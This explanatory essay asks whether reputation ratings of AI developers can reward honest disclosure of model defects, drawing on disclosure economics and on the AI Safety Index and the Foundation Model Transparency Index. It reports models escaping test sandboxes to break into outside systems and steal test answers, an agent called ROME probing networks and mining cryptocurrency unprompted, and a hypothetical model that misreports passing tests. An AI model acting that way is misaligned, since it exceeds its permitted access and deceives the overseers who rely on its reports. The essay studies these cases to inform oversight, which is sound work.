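# Can reputation ratings of AI developers reward honest disclosure of model defects?

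## Who rates AI developers, and why a reported defect is hard to read

A reputation rating is a grade or score that an outsider gives a company and publishes to inform customers, investors, regulators or the public. Credit agencies have graded borrowers this way for more than a century, and buyers in online marketplaces grade sellers after a purchase. Ratings of AI developers are much newer, and one of the longest-running began in 2023. The case for them starts from the fact that a developer trains a model, tests it and watches people use it, while everyone else sees mostly what the developer decides to publish.

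AI developers are least eager to publish facts about their models' defects. A defect is a dangerous capability, harmful tendency, failed safeguard or incident in a model that its developer would rather not have. Two companies disclosed serious defects in July 2026. OpenAI announced that its models had escaped from a sealed test environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the answers to the test they were taking. Anthropic then reviewed its own records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier, after a contractor mistakenly connected a test environment to the internet.

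Anthropic's announcement was a self-report, a developer's disclosure of a defect before anyone else has made it known. Concealment means knowing of a defect and not reporting it. According to *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026), nobody noticed Anthropic's break-ins when they happened, so in the months before its review the company was not concealing anything, because it had not looked. It is nearly impossible for outsiders to tell a developer that is concealing a defect from one that has not looked for it, since neither reports anything.

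Some concealed defects come out anyway, through users, auditors, rivals or staff, and the chance of that is the detection probability. Freedman and Hadfield, who both argue for licensed outside verifiers, put it very low. They write that if OpenAI or Anthropic had kept quiet, no independent institution would have discovered the incidents. That may be right about institutions, but Hugging Face's own security team had noticed suspicious activity, so OpenAI could hardly have counted on its incident staying hidden, though Anthropic probably could have.

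Developers usually report defects in their own models in a model card, which some call a system card. They publish this document with the model to describe its tests, abilities and known faults. Much of what outsiders know about a model's defects comes from this document, which the developer writes. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require something similar. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, developers of the largest models would have to publish a report on each new model's capabilities, intended uses, restrictions and risk assessments. They could still black out passages to protect trade secrets, security or public safety.

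### The raters and their readers

Advocacy groups and universities publish the best-known ratings. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts gave nine companies letter grades, using model cards, research papers, benchmark results and the companies' answers to a survey. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), from Stanford CRFM, a university research centre, scores 13 companies on 100 indicators of how much they disclose. When the index launched, co-creator Rishi Bommasani hoped the comparison would motivate companies to be more open and would guide policymakers, as Stanford HAI reported in *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

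Academic raters have mostly worked from what companies say about themselves. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies and excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They thought this fairer because "companies themselves control their scores by deciding what information to publish". That rule is reasonable for rating openness but alarming for rating safety. FAR.AI, a research organisation, instead attacks the models itself. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), its staff measured what an attacker would have to spend to make each of four models reliably help with a chemical, biological or cyber attack, a figure that a developer cannot improve by leaving something out of a model card.

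Other raters grade safety frameworks, the policies in which developers set out how they will identify, assess and reduce catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria for the organisation SaferAI. The scores cover what developers promise, and the paper lists as a limitation that their practice may differ. But breaking these promises can now bring legal penalties, since California requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of it.

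Paid auditors see more than outsiders do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit of a leading AI developer as rigorous third-party verification of its safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep access to non-public information. An audit works as a reputation rating only if outsiders can read the verdict, and *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that developers currently have substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of such assessments. Demand for audits is about to grow, because in December 2026 SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed with the White House to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. The pledge is voluntary and sets no date for finishing the work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model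 safety’*). The company picks and pays its auditor, an arrangement known in credit ratings as issuer-pays.

Congress is considering a more formal version. An independent verification organisation, or IVO, would be a private body that the government licenses to assess AI developers. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would require the very largest developers to hire one and give it access to their unredacted records at any time. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal bills as they stood in early December. The revised FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act rely on IVOs, while the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies.

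Governments already assess some models directly. OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" because the US government had asked for time to assess its capabilities, according to *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House has since announced a framework for such evaluations but is not releasing it. If a test's standards are secret, a customer or investor can learn little from it except that the model eventually went on sale.

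Stelling and colleagues expect a public grade to influence a developer most when it affects recruitment or dealings with regulators. They also expect investors to use grades to judge their exposure to AI risk, and companies that build products on someone else's model to judge what liability they might inherit. Brundage and colleagues argue that government purchasing offices and insurers could use audits in the same way. Some insurers now exclude AI harms altogether because they cannot price them. However, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) warns, from experience with cyber insurance, that policyholders and insurers sometimes suppress the findings of an investigation to avoid creating evidence of negligence.

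These readers do not all need the same information. Someone choosing a model for a hospital wants to know how often it fails. A regulator deciding whether to believe a developer's next report wants to know how candid the developer was in the last one, and a safety researcher weighing a job offer may care about that too.

### Six faults against none

Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, release similar models in the same week. Alder has spent three months attacking its own model, and its model card lists six faults. For example, the model gives partial help with a dangerous pathogen if the request is framed as fiction, and it sometimes reports that code passed its tests when it did not. Birch ran a few standard benchmarks over several days, and its model card lists no faults.

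A customer who puts the two cards side by side sees six against none. What that comparison is worth depends on three quantities, of which the customer can see none:

faults published = faults present × share found × share reported

Alder's six reported defects could come from a model with ten defects, if Alder found six and reported them all, or from a model with forty, if Alder found twelve and reported half. Birch's zero could mean that its model has no defects. It could also mean that the model has thirty and that Birch either didn't search seriously or searched thoroughly and chose not to report what it found.

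A reported fault is evidence that the model is faulty, which should lower a reader's opinion of the developer, but also that the developer is honest and diligent, which should raise it. Which should count for more depends on how developers differ. Fewer published faults would indicate better models if all developers searched equally hard and reported everything, while more would indicate a more diligent and honest developer if all models were equally faulty. The industry is somewhere between these two cases, and outsiders have little evidence of where. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely shows the precise conditions of a developer's test, or whether the developer softened or withheld a bad result.

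A rater must still decide how to score a published fault. If it deducts a mark for each one, Alder finishes below Birch, and the easiest way for Alder to climb next year is to test less or write a shorter card. If it adds a mark for each one, developers can pad their cards with trivial faults, and the hospital may buy the more dangerous model because its developer reported more of them. The rater could partly solve this by giving two grades, one for how fully a developer discloses what it knows and one for how safe its models are. Alder might then get an A for disclosure and a C for safety. But as long as the safety grade draws on Alder's own model card, Alder is still supplying the evidence against itself, while Birch's safety grade is based on very little evidence. The rater needs evidence that did not come from the developer, or a rule for what to do when there is none.

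### Looking, reporting and fixing

People who want ratings to make AI safer usually want developers to look for defects, report the ones they find, and fix them. They often don't distinguish between these aims, even though a rating can advance one and set back another.

Looking for defects comes first and gets the least attention. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies scored near zero on commitments to search for previously unknown risks. The companies' frameworks concentrate on categories chosen in advance, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Rules about reporting do not help here. In October 2026 the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to report rogue behaviour by their models (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). A developer in Anthropic's position before its review could have fully obeyed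 that instruction and reported nothing. Worse, a heavy penalty for concealing known defects gives a cautious legal department a reason to prefer not knowing about them, and Birch, which never looked, would escape that penalty.

The developer's interests and the public's conflict most visibly over reporting. Stress test results are useful to outsiders largely because they can be bad. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) predicts that developers will withhold results that point to inadequate safeguards. A disclosure grade bears directly on whether developers report such results.

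A developer can fix a fault without reporting it, or list it in the model card year after year without fixing it. If Alder quietly repairs all six faults before release, its customers are better off, but Birch learns nothing about faults that its own model may well share. A rating that rewards repair by counting only unrepaired faults also gives Alder a motive to delay each report until the repair is ready, even though early warning is often what defenders need most. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) raised the legal side of this problem. They asked what would protect a developer that disclosed a risk before it had a remedy, and suggested safe-harbour rules, which shield those who report in good faith.

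### Evidence from older ratings

AI developers have been rated for only a few years, which is too short a record to settle how a rating should work, so a designer has to draw on older systems. Credit ratings are relevant to who should choose and pay the rater, because bond issuers have for decades usually paid the agencies that grade them. Online feedback is relevant to how to keep grades informative, because marketplace scores tend to cluster near the top of the scale. China's enterprise credit scores, which authorities use to grade companies on their record of compliance, are relevant to what consequences a grade should have and how a company can clear a violation from its file.

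None of the three fits AI developers well. Credit agencies grade thousands of borrowers, and marketplaces have millions of sellers. The FRONTIER Act targets a "handful of companies", according to its co-sponsor Scott Franklin, quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). With so few firms, a rater cannot easily check whether its good grades predicted fewer incidents, and an auditor that loses one client may lose a large part of its income. AI systems also change faster than a company's debts. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, as developers adjust their models and the software around them.

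Unlike a borrower's admission of a missed payment, a detailed account of how to get past a model's safeguards may teach others how to do harm. The workshop participants therefore favoured publishing the general findings and keeping the details for trusted technical bodies, so a rater without access would have to grade a disclosure it cannot read in full. Rivals can also learn from disclosures. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a laboratory whose warning about a dangerous capability also signals how far its research has got, which may lead a competitor to bring forward its next investment. In the model, this harms advanced laboratories the most, so they withhold reports more often than others do. The result is theoretical, but if it holds in practice, the developers with the most important defects to report also have the strongest reason to withhold them.

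The last difference is that the people harmed by AI may not be the developer's customers. A buyer who receives a broken lamp can leave a bad review, and a bondholder who loses money will read the grades more carefully next time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, observes that many potential harms from AI fall on third parties and concludes that companies may have too little incentive to reduce them. For example, the victims of a cyberattack carried out with a model's help may never have bought anything from its developer. A developer with a poor grade might therefore lose few sales, even when the danger is large, unless insurers, regulators or purchasing offices act on the grade.

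## Working out when disclosure pays

Economists who study disclosure have mostly written about sellers of ordinary goods and managers of listed companies. One of their earliest results is that a firm may be unable to hide bad news even when no law requires the firm to disclose it. If that held for AI developers, a rater would only need to check that their disclosures are true.

### Why silence should give a firm away

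*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains the argument with boxes of apples. Buyers can tell from the size of a box that it holds between 0 and 100 apples, and they know that the seller has counted them. The seller may print the exact number on the box, a minimum, or nothing, but may not lie.

Suppose buyers at first assume that a blank box holds 50 apples, the average. Every seller with more than 50 then gains by printing the number. The remaining blank boxes hold 50 or fewer, so buyers lower their guess to 25, and sellers with more than 25 start printing too. The guess falls to about 12, then to 6, and so on until buyers assume that a blank box is empty. Economists call this unraveling. The same happens with vague labels. Grossman points out that "at least six apples" must mean exactly six, because a seller with seven would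 have printed seven. By the same logic, someone who reads in a model card that "fewer than 5% of attacks succeeded" should assume a figure just under 5%.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them but not falsify them. The buyer assumes that whatever he leaves out is unfavourable, so the salesman can do no better than to reveal everything relevant to the purchase.

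Grossman asked whether the law should force sellers to disclose or merely forbid them to lie. Forbidding lies is enough where unraveling works. Unraveling works only if disclosure is free, buyers can check what is disclosed, they draw the right conclusion from silence, and they know that the seller has the information. Milgrom called the last condition extreme. His proof assumes that the buyer can verify both the product data and the statement "I have reported everything I know", but nobody outside an AI developer can verify such a statement today.

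Grossman also considered products whose quality is hard to verify. A carmaker cannot easily prove that it built a car well, but it can promise to pay if the car breaks down. Buyers will suspect a seller who offers less than a full warranty. An AI developer could make a similar promise to its customers, but the promise would not cover harm to anyone else.

### Where the argument breaks down

Disclosure is rarely free, and Verrecchia's 1983 model adds a fixed cost for it. Richarson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, summarises the result that the higher this cost, the better the news must be before a firm publishes it. In the apple example, suppose printing a label costs as much as 10 apples and all numbers of apples are equally likely. Sellers with fewer than 20 apples then leave their boxes blank. Buyers know this, so they pay for 10 apples, the average in a blank box. A seller with 20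 gets the value of 10 either way, while one with 15 would get only 5 by printing. If a label costs 20 apples, the cut-off rises to 40, and if it costs 50, nobody prints one.

The cost in this example is the same for every box. For an AI developer, it probably rises with the seriousness of the defect, because disclosing a worse defect gives attackers more to exploit and lawyers more to use against the developer.

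Richarson also reports a later result by Verrecchia that firms withhold less when their information is more precise, because readers punish silence more when they know the firm has a precise figure. A developer with a vague worry about its model can therefore keep quiet more safely than one with a measured failure rate, which may be one reason for a developer not to measure.

Another obstacle is that readers may not know whether the firm has anything to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, explains why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without changing what the firm earns. If investors think a manager may have no forecast, they cannot treat silence as proof of bad news, so they may mistake a manager who is withholding a bad forecast for one who has no forecast.

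Suppose now that only some sellers have counted the apples in their boxes, and buyers know the proportion but cannot tell who has counted. Sellers who have not counted must leave the box blank. If half the sellers have counted, a blank box is worth about 41 apples to a buyer, and every seller who has counted fewer than 41 keeps quiet. If 90% have counted, the figure falls to 24. Even when 99% have counted, sellers with fewer than 9 apples can still hide among the few who have not. A little honest ignorance therefore allows a good deal of concealment, and there is probably more than a little among AI developers. A developer like Birch makes it harder to identify any rival that searched thoroughly and kept the results to itself.

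A rater can reduce that cover by learning which tests a developer ran, even if the developer refuses to share the results. In Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, investors sometimes find out whether a firm has received information. The more likely they are to find out, the worse the news the firm is willing to publish.

It matters which of these obstacles is the main one, because the same change can affect them differently. In *Disclosing to Informed Traders*, Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith (2023) modelled both for a manager facing investors who have some information of their own. Making shares easier to trade led to more disclosure when disclosure was costly and everyone knew that the manager was informed, but could lead to less when investors were unsure whether the manager was informed.

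### Readers who trust silence

Unraveling also depends on readers being suspicious enough of silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in the laboratory with a game much like Grossman's boxes. A sender saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and either showed it to a receiver or stayed silent. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more for high ones. Senders could not lie, disclosure was free, and receivers knew that the sender had seen the number, so in theory only 1s should have stayed hidden.

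In practice, senders showed the high numbers and hid the low ones. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback on how their guesses had turned out. Receivers need to be only a little too trusting for senders to gain by hiding low numbers. If senders hide every 1 and every 2, the correct guess after silence is 1.5, but a sender holding a 2 who expects the receiver to guess 2.5 earns more by hiding it. Jin and colleagues asked senders what they expected receivers to do, and their answers were accurate on average, so the senders were knowingly taking advantage of the receivers' trust.

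A guessing game is very different from buying hospital software, and professional buyers may be harder to fool. But the finding about feedback applies fairly well to AI. A receiver in the laboratory can learn the true number a minute later, whereas a customer who reads a model card that reports no defects may never learn what the developer left out, and so has little chance to become more suspicious with experience.

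Readers also have limited time. Milgrom analysed a version of his game in which the buyer can take in only some of the salesman's data, and found an equilibrium in which the salesman always reports the most favourable pieces. The buyer correctly assumes that everything left out is no better than the worst piece reported, but does not learn how much worse it is. A developer writing a one-page summary of a long model card is in a similar position to the salesman. A rater with more time can help by reading the whole card.

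### A duty to report can discourage testing

In the models so far, the firm gets its information without effort or expense. An AI developer has to test for it, and may test less if a bad result would harm the company. The testing problem is that a duty or penalty applying only to what a firm knows gives it a reason not to find out.

Farrell (1986) and Shavell (1994) observed that firms have more reason to gather information when they do not have to disclose it. In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) asked whether the public could be better off without a duty to disclose. In their main model, each firm sells a product that may harm its buyers, and can pay to learn how large the harm is. Without a duty, a firm publishes a good result but can hide a bad one, because buyers cannot tell it from a firm that never tested. Under a duty, the firm has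 to publish either result, which makes testing worth less to it, so fewer firms test.

A firm under a duty gains from testing only if

average profit after publishing the result − profit if buyers assume average harm > cost of the test

In Polinsky and Shavell's model, the left-hand side is always positive because a firm can adjust its price once buyers know the risk. The duty to disclose therefore reduces testing, but firms with cheap tests still run them.

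An AI developer may be in a worse position. Suppose Birch will earn 100 if readers think its model is about average, 110 if it publishes a clean result from a serious test, and 70 if it publishes a serious fault, and it thinks the two results are equally likely. Under a duty to publish, testing earns it 90 on average, less than the 100 it earns without testing, so it would refuse even a free test. Without the duty, readers become more suspicious of silence, so staying silent earns Birch perhaps 95. If it tests, it can publish a clean result for 110 or hide a bad one for 95, an average of 102.5. It will therefore test as long as the test costs less than 7.5.

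When firms obey a duty to disclose, buyers conclude that a silent firm has not tested, and they assume only average harm. Without the duty, they have to consider that the firm may be hiding something. This difference matters most when testing costs nothing, which is the case that *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1984) examines. Nobody then believes a firm that says it hasn't tested unless there is a duty to disclose, since it could have tested for free, and unraveling pushes it to test and publish. With a duty, the firm can decline to test and buyers will believe that it did not.

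Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for the public. But their case for voluntary disclosure is that firms that test more find and publish more good news, which can outweigh the bad news they suppress. This is of limited use to a rater of AI developers, whose main concern is the bad news. In the example, Birch does test once the duty to disclose is removed, but outsiders never hear about the fault and benefit only if Birch repairs it.

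A developer under a duty to disclose also has a reason to test if it can repair the defects it finds. If Birch could fix the fault before release and earn 94 instead of 70, testing would bring in 102 on average, and Birch would test if the test cost less than 2. The testing problem is therefore worst for defects that a developer can find but not fix, and for defects that harm people who are not its customers.

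The effect of a duty to disclose also depends on liability. If the law makes a firm pay for all the harm its product does, however careful it was, buyers in Polinsky and Shavell's model stop caring about the risk because they know they will be compensated. The firm builds the expected harm into its price, and a duty to disclose makes no difference to buyers or to the firm's willingness to test. If the firm is liable only when it has been careless, it takes enough care to avoid paying, and the full testing problem returns.

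One remedy is to require tests as well as disclosure. Polinsky and Shavell agree that a duty to disclose would do no damage if a government could perfectly control how much firms test, but they doubt that regulators know enough to do so. They point out that American rules require bicycle makers to test their brakes for a rider of 150 pounds, but not for a heavier one. Mattress makers must expose a mattress to a flame for 30 minutes, but need not check whether the smoke is poisonous. Rules for AI developers could easily have similar gaps, since the most worrying defects include those that nobody has thought to list.

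Tougher enforcement does not solve the problem either. In *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules*, Dahm, González and Porteiro (2017) modelled a firm that faces a fine if an inspector catches it holding back results. Stricter monitoring reduced selective reporting, but it also made the firm search less for information, and the best policy sometimes tolerated some selective reporting. Punishing concealment as hard as possible could therefore discourage AI developers from testing. How much it does so depends on whether they would test anyway. They have commercial reasons to look for bugs that annoy customers, but much weaker ones to check whether a model would, for example, help with a pathogen, because few customers will ever request that.

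### The disclosure condition

Now take a developer that has already found a defect. It can report the defect and accept the consequences, or conceal it and hope. Reporting may lower its rating, and it also has costs outside the rating, such as lost sales or lawsuits. If the developer conceals the defect and gets caught, both losses are larger, but this happens only with some probability. A developer that cares about its expected losses reports the defect when

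rating loss from disclosing + outside cost of disclosing < detection probability × (rating loss if caught + outside cost if caught)

Suppose that disclosing a defect costs a developer $5 million through its rating and $20 million in other ways, while getting caught concealing it costs $40 million through the rating and $60 million in other ways. These numbers are invented. Reporting the defect costs $25 million for certain, and concealing it has an expected cost of $100 million times the probability of detection. Reporting therefore costs less only if the developer thinks the probability of detection is above 25%.

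| Situation | Cost of disclosing | Expected cost of concealing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection probability 0.2 | 5 + 20 = 25 | 0.2 × 100 = 20 | Conceal |
| Detection probability 0.3 | 5 + 20 = 25 | 0.3 × 100 = 30 | Disclose |
| Detection probability 0.2, and the rater gives a credit of 3 for disclosing | −3 + 20 = 17 | 0.2 × 100 = 20 | Disclose |
| Same credit, but detection probability 0.02 | −3 + 20 = 17 | 0.02 × 100 = 2 | Conceal |
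| Same credit, detection probability 0.2, but outside cost of disclosing 60 | −3 + 60 = 57 | 0.2 × 100 = 20 | Conceal |

The credit changes the decision in the third row because the developer was already close to indifferent. With the credit, reporting becomes the better choice at a detection probability of 0.17 instead of 0.25, so it changes the decision only for developers whose estimate falls between those figures. Developers with higher estimates would have reported anyway, while those with lower estimates still conceal the defect.

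Harsher grades for concealment have the same limit. At a detection probability of 0.2, the rater could also get the developer to report by raising the rating loss for getting caught from 40 to more than 65. At 0.02, the loss would have to exceed 1,190, and no grade is worth that much to a company. Raising the detection probability is more effective. Each extra 0.1 adds 10 to the expected loss from concealment, while turning a rating loss of 5 for disclosure into a gain of 3 adds only 8 to the payoff from disclosing. A rater with a limited budget may do better to spend it on finding concealed defects than on refining its rating scale.

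The July 2026 incidents are a rough check on this condition. OpenAI had little reason to expect that its break-in would stay hidden, so the condition predicts that it would disclose. Anthropic's announcement is harder to predict. With a low probability of detection, disclosure would be worthwhile only if it did the company very little harm or brought some benefit. Perhaps the harm was small because the announcement came just after a rival's more dramatic one. Anthropic may also have worried about leaks from its own staff, or thought that disclosure was right whatever the consequences. The condition leaves out that last motive, and a rater should avoid designing a scheme that assumes no developer has it.

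It also treats the reaction to silence as fixed, when readers may become more trusting as detection improves. If auditors catch most concealed defects, a developer that has reported nothing and has not been caught looks more reliable, so successful concealment brings a larger reward. Dye (2017), in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, found a case in which this kind of effect outweighs the deterrent. The seller of an asset owes the buyers damages if they catch it withholding an estimate of the asset's value. When the damages or the chance of getting caught go up, the seller discloses less often, probably because buyers who expect compensation will pay more for an asset whose seller has kept quiet. A rating should mostly avoid this problem because a lower grade doesn't compensate anyone, but a scheme that made developers pay damages to their customers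 might not.

A more serious gap is that the condition applies only to a developer that knows about the defect. Suppose the rater deducts 40 only for proven concealment. A developer that never looked then loses 60 if the defect comes out, but its rating does not fall. At a detection probability of 0.2, its expected loss is 12, compared with 20 if it knew and concealed the defect and 17 if it disclosed the defect and received the credit. The credit gives a developer that has found a defect a reason to report it, but the developer would have been better off not finding it.

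The rater can change this by deducting the 40 whenever an unreported defect is discovered, whether or not the developer knew about it. A developer unaware of a defect then also loses 20 on average, so finding and reporting it saves 3, minus the cost of the test. This resembles the liability rule in Polinsky and Shavell under which firms pay for all harm regardless of care. It penalizes even a developer that searched thoroughly and missed the defect, but the rater no longer has to prove what the developer knew.

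### What a clean report is worth

A rater also has to decide how to judge a developer that reports no defects, and that depends almost entirely on how good the developer's testing was. Suppose 100 of 200 models have a serious fault, and every developer reports any fault it finds and never reports one that doesn't exist.

Suppose 100 of 200 models have a serious fault, and developers disclose every fault they find. If their tests catch 90% of the faults, they miss 10 and publish 110 clean reports, 100 for sound models and 10 for faulty ones. A clean report then lowers the chance of a serious fault from 50% to 9%. If the tests catch only 20%, the developers miss 80 faults and publish 180 clean reports, so a clean report lowers the chance only to 44%. Readers therefore learn little from a clean report unless the developer tests carefully.

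Concealing faults makes a clean report less trustworthy, just as poor testing does, so a developer that tests well but hides what it finds can deserve little more trust than one that tests poorly. Suppose the developers catch 90 of the 100 faults but report only half of those. The clean reports now cover 45 models with hidden faults, 10 with missed faults and the 100 sound models, so a model with a clean report has a 35% chance of being faulty.

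How far a rater can trust a clean report also depends on how common the fault is. If 180 of the 200 models had a serious fault, a model with a clean report would still have a 47% chance of having one, even if the tests caught 90% of the faults and developers reported everything they found. If the tests caught only 20%, the chance would be 88%. A rater should therefore be slow to believe any clean report about a kind of fault that most models have, such as safeguards that a determined attacker can get around.

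So a rater that gives Birch full marks for its empty list is treating a 44% chance of a serious fault as close to zero. An "untested" rating would be more accurate until there is evidence of how hard Birch looked for faults.

That evidence may be easier to get than disclosure of the defects themselves, because unraveling works better for effort than for findings. A developer cannot claim not to know how much testing it has done. Publishing the number of hours, the methods and the outside testers involved takes little work and gives attackers little help. A professional rater can also be more suspicious than the receivers in the laboratory. If it treats a missing account of testing as a sign of little testing, developers that test seriously have a strong reason to publish one, and soon only those that tested least will not.

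However, the hours spent on testing are easier to verify than its quality, and a developer can spend many of them on tests it expects to pass. In *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019) studied sellers who choose both which test to run and whether to publish the result. They found that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate such a market, and that a planner could improve the information buyers get by raising the standard for a pass. An AI rater that gives credit for testing would similarly have to set a minimum for what counts as a serious search, rather than leave that to the developer.

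## What present ratings count, and how developers have responded

Some marks in the best-known ratings of AI developers depend on what a developer admits about its own models, although none of these ratings was designed mainly to reward self-reports. The raters publish enough of their methods to show which marks these are.

### How the AI Safety Index reaches a grade

The Future of Life Institute published its first AI Safety Index in November 2024 and its fourth in July 2026. For the latest edition, its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and arranged it under 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. They also sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven expert reviewers then read the evidence and graded the companies in the domains they knew about.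 The institute set no weights for the indicators, so one reviewer could treat a company's incident record as decisive while another almost ignored it. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domains.

Anthropic came first with a C+, or 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4. OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all got an F. A C+ starts at 2.3, so OpenAI missed it by 0.02. The report lists OpenAI's grade as a C in the scorecard but a C+ in the text. OpenAI had a C+ in the previous edition, so a reader who compares only the letters will conclude that it slipped. But an average of seven people's opinions is far too imprecise to establish a gap of 0.02.

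In early December 2026, the summer edition was still the latest listed on the Future of Life Institute's home page. Its evidence stops in June, so the reviewers have not yet graded OpenAI and Anthropic on the break-ins they disclosed in July.

### Following one fault through the index

One of Alder's six faults is that its model gives partial help with a dangerous pathogen when a user frames the request as fiction. Describing this fault in the model card could affect Alder's grade in at least three domains.

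The reviewers' risk assessment grade depends on both how well a company tests its model and how dangerous the model is. An A requires comprehensive, state-of-the-art testing and "no serious harm potential", while a B requires serious harms to be "well-controlled". Alder's three months of testing would bring it closer to an A, but the fault it found could rule one out. If the scale is taken literally, a company that discovers its model is dangerous can't get top marks. Separate grades for disclosure and safety would avoid this.

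Companies that published worrying results did better than companies that published little or nothing. Anthropic wrote that it could not be confident whether Claude Opus 4.7 had crossed its threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI put GPT-5.5 in its "High" category for biological and cyber capabilities, and Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached its alert threshold for cyberattacks. All three companies got a C+. Meta reported that its Muse Spark model would be high-risk for chemical and biological weapons without safeguards, and got a D+. Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral disclosed little or nothing about tests for dangerous capabilities, and each got an F. The reviewers also judged how much testing the companies did, so these grades don't prove that an admission earned credit in itself. But Birch, with its few standard benchmarks, would probably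 get an F too.

Alder's disclosures matter less in the current harms domain, because four of its nine indicators use benchmarks from outside groups. One of these, HarmBench, measures how well a model resists attempts to get around its safeguards. OpenAI's and Alibaba's models scored 0.99 and Mistral's scored 0.47. If a benchmark includes dangerous requests disguised as fiction, Alder's fault will lower its score whether or not the model card mentions it, so Alder gains nothing there by leaving it out. However, benchmarks detect only the kinds of fault their designers thought of, and the Future of Life Institute treats good results as a minimum.

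Another indicator in the same domain covers publicly reported safety incidents that caused or could have caused serious harm. Reviewers consider whether harm occurred, whether the company was open about the incident and whether it put things right. Alder could lose marks here for potential harm, although a fault that nobody has exploited may not count as an incident. Reviewers never see incidents that a company successfully conceals.

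Alder's rating for information sharing should improve, since one of the ten indicators there covers incident reporting. The institute's notes on that indicator list openness about warning signs found during development as good practice.

Some real disclosures have already gone through this process. In September 2025 Anthropic detected that a group it identified as Chinese and state-sponsored was using its Claude Code tool to attack about thirty organisations. It banned the accounts, notified affected organisations and published a report. The institute's staff listed the episode under both current harms and information sharing. Anthropic got the highest grade in both categories, a B- for current harms and a B+ for information sharing.

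Alibaba's self-report was treated differently. Its researchers described in a paper how an AI agent called ROME, without being instructed to, had probed internal networks during training, opened a connection to an outside computer and diverted processors to mine cryptocurrency. Alibaba's firewall had caught it. The institute's staff listed this under current harms, where reviewers credited the company with having "properly addressed it". Under information sharing, where Alibaba got a D, the entry on its incident reporting mentions only Chinese regulations. Reviewers had the whole file and could still have given credit for the paper as a disclosure, but the staff had presented it only as a harm.

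DeepSeek's worst entry came from outside researchers at the security firm Wiz, who found one of its databases open to anyone on the internet. It held over a million records, including users' chats. DeepSeek closed the database but never replied to the researchers. The episode appears only under current harms, as a rater who wants to reward self-reports would prefer.

These effects on the overall grade are all small. Neighbouring grades are 0.3 or 0.4 points apart, and each domain counts for a sixth of the total. If every reviewer raised Alder by one step for information sharing, its overall score would rise by 0.05 to 0.07, and a one-step fall in current harms would roughly cancel that. Even if a hidden fault came out and every reviewer took a full letter off Alder's grade in one domain, its overall score would fall by only 0.17. Both rating terms in the disclosure condition are therefore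 close to zero, and the decision depends almost entirely on what a developer stands to lose outside the rating. Readers who look at the domain grades would see more of a difference.

### What a point for transparency measures

Stanford's index works more like a checklist, with one point for each of 100 indicators a company satisfies. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives each indicator a name, a short definition, notes on what would satisfy it and an example of a satisfactory disclosure. Thirty-four indicators cover the resources that went into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover how people use it.

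On one indicator, a developer gets a point if it evaluated the model's risks before release and published the evaluation with the model. Alder would get the point with its six faults, and so would a rival whose model had none. This avoids penalising a developer for what it finds. But a developer that published only its three most flattering test results might get the point too, since a rater can't easily tell what is missing.

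By a rough count, only 22 of the index's 100 indicators concern risk testing, safeguards, incidents, or ways for outsiders and staff to raise problems. A developer could therefore score about 78 without admitting any fault in its model. IBM's 95, the highest score in the index's history, must include at least 17 of those 22 points. But a company can earn most of the 22 by describing a policy, a test or a safeguard, without admitting that anything went wrong.

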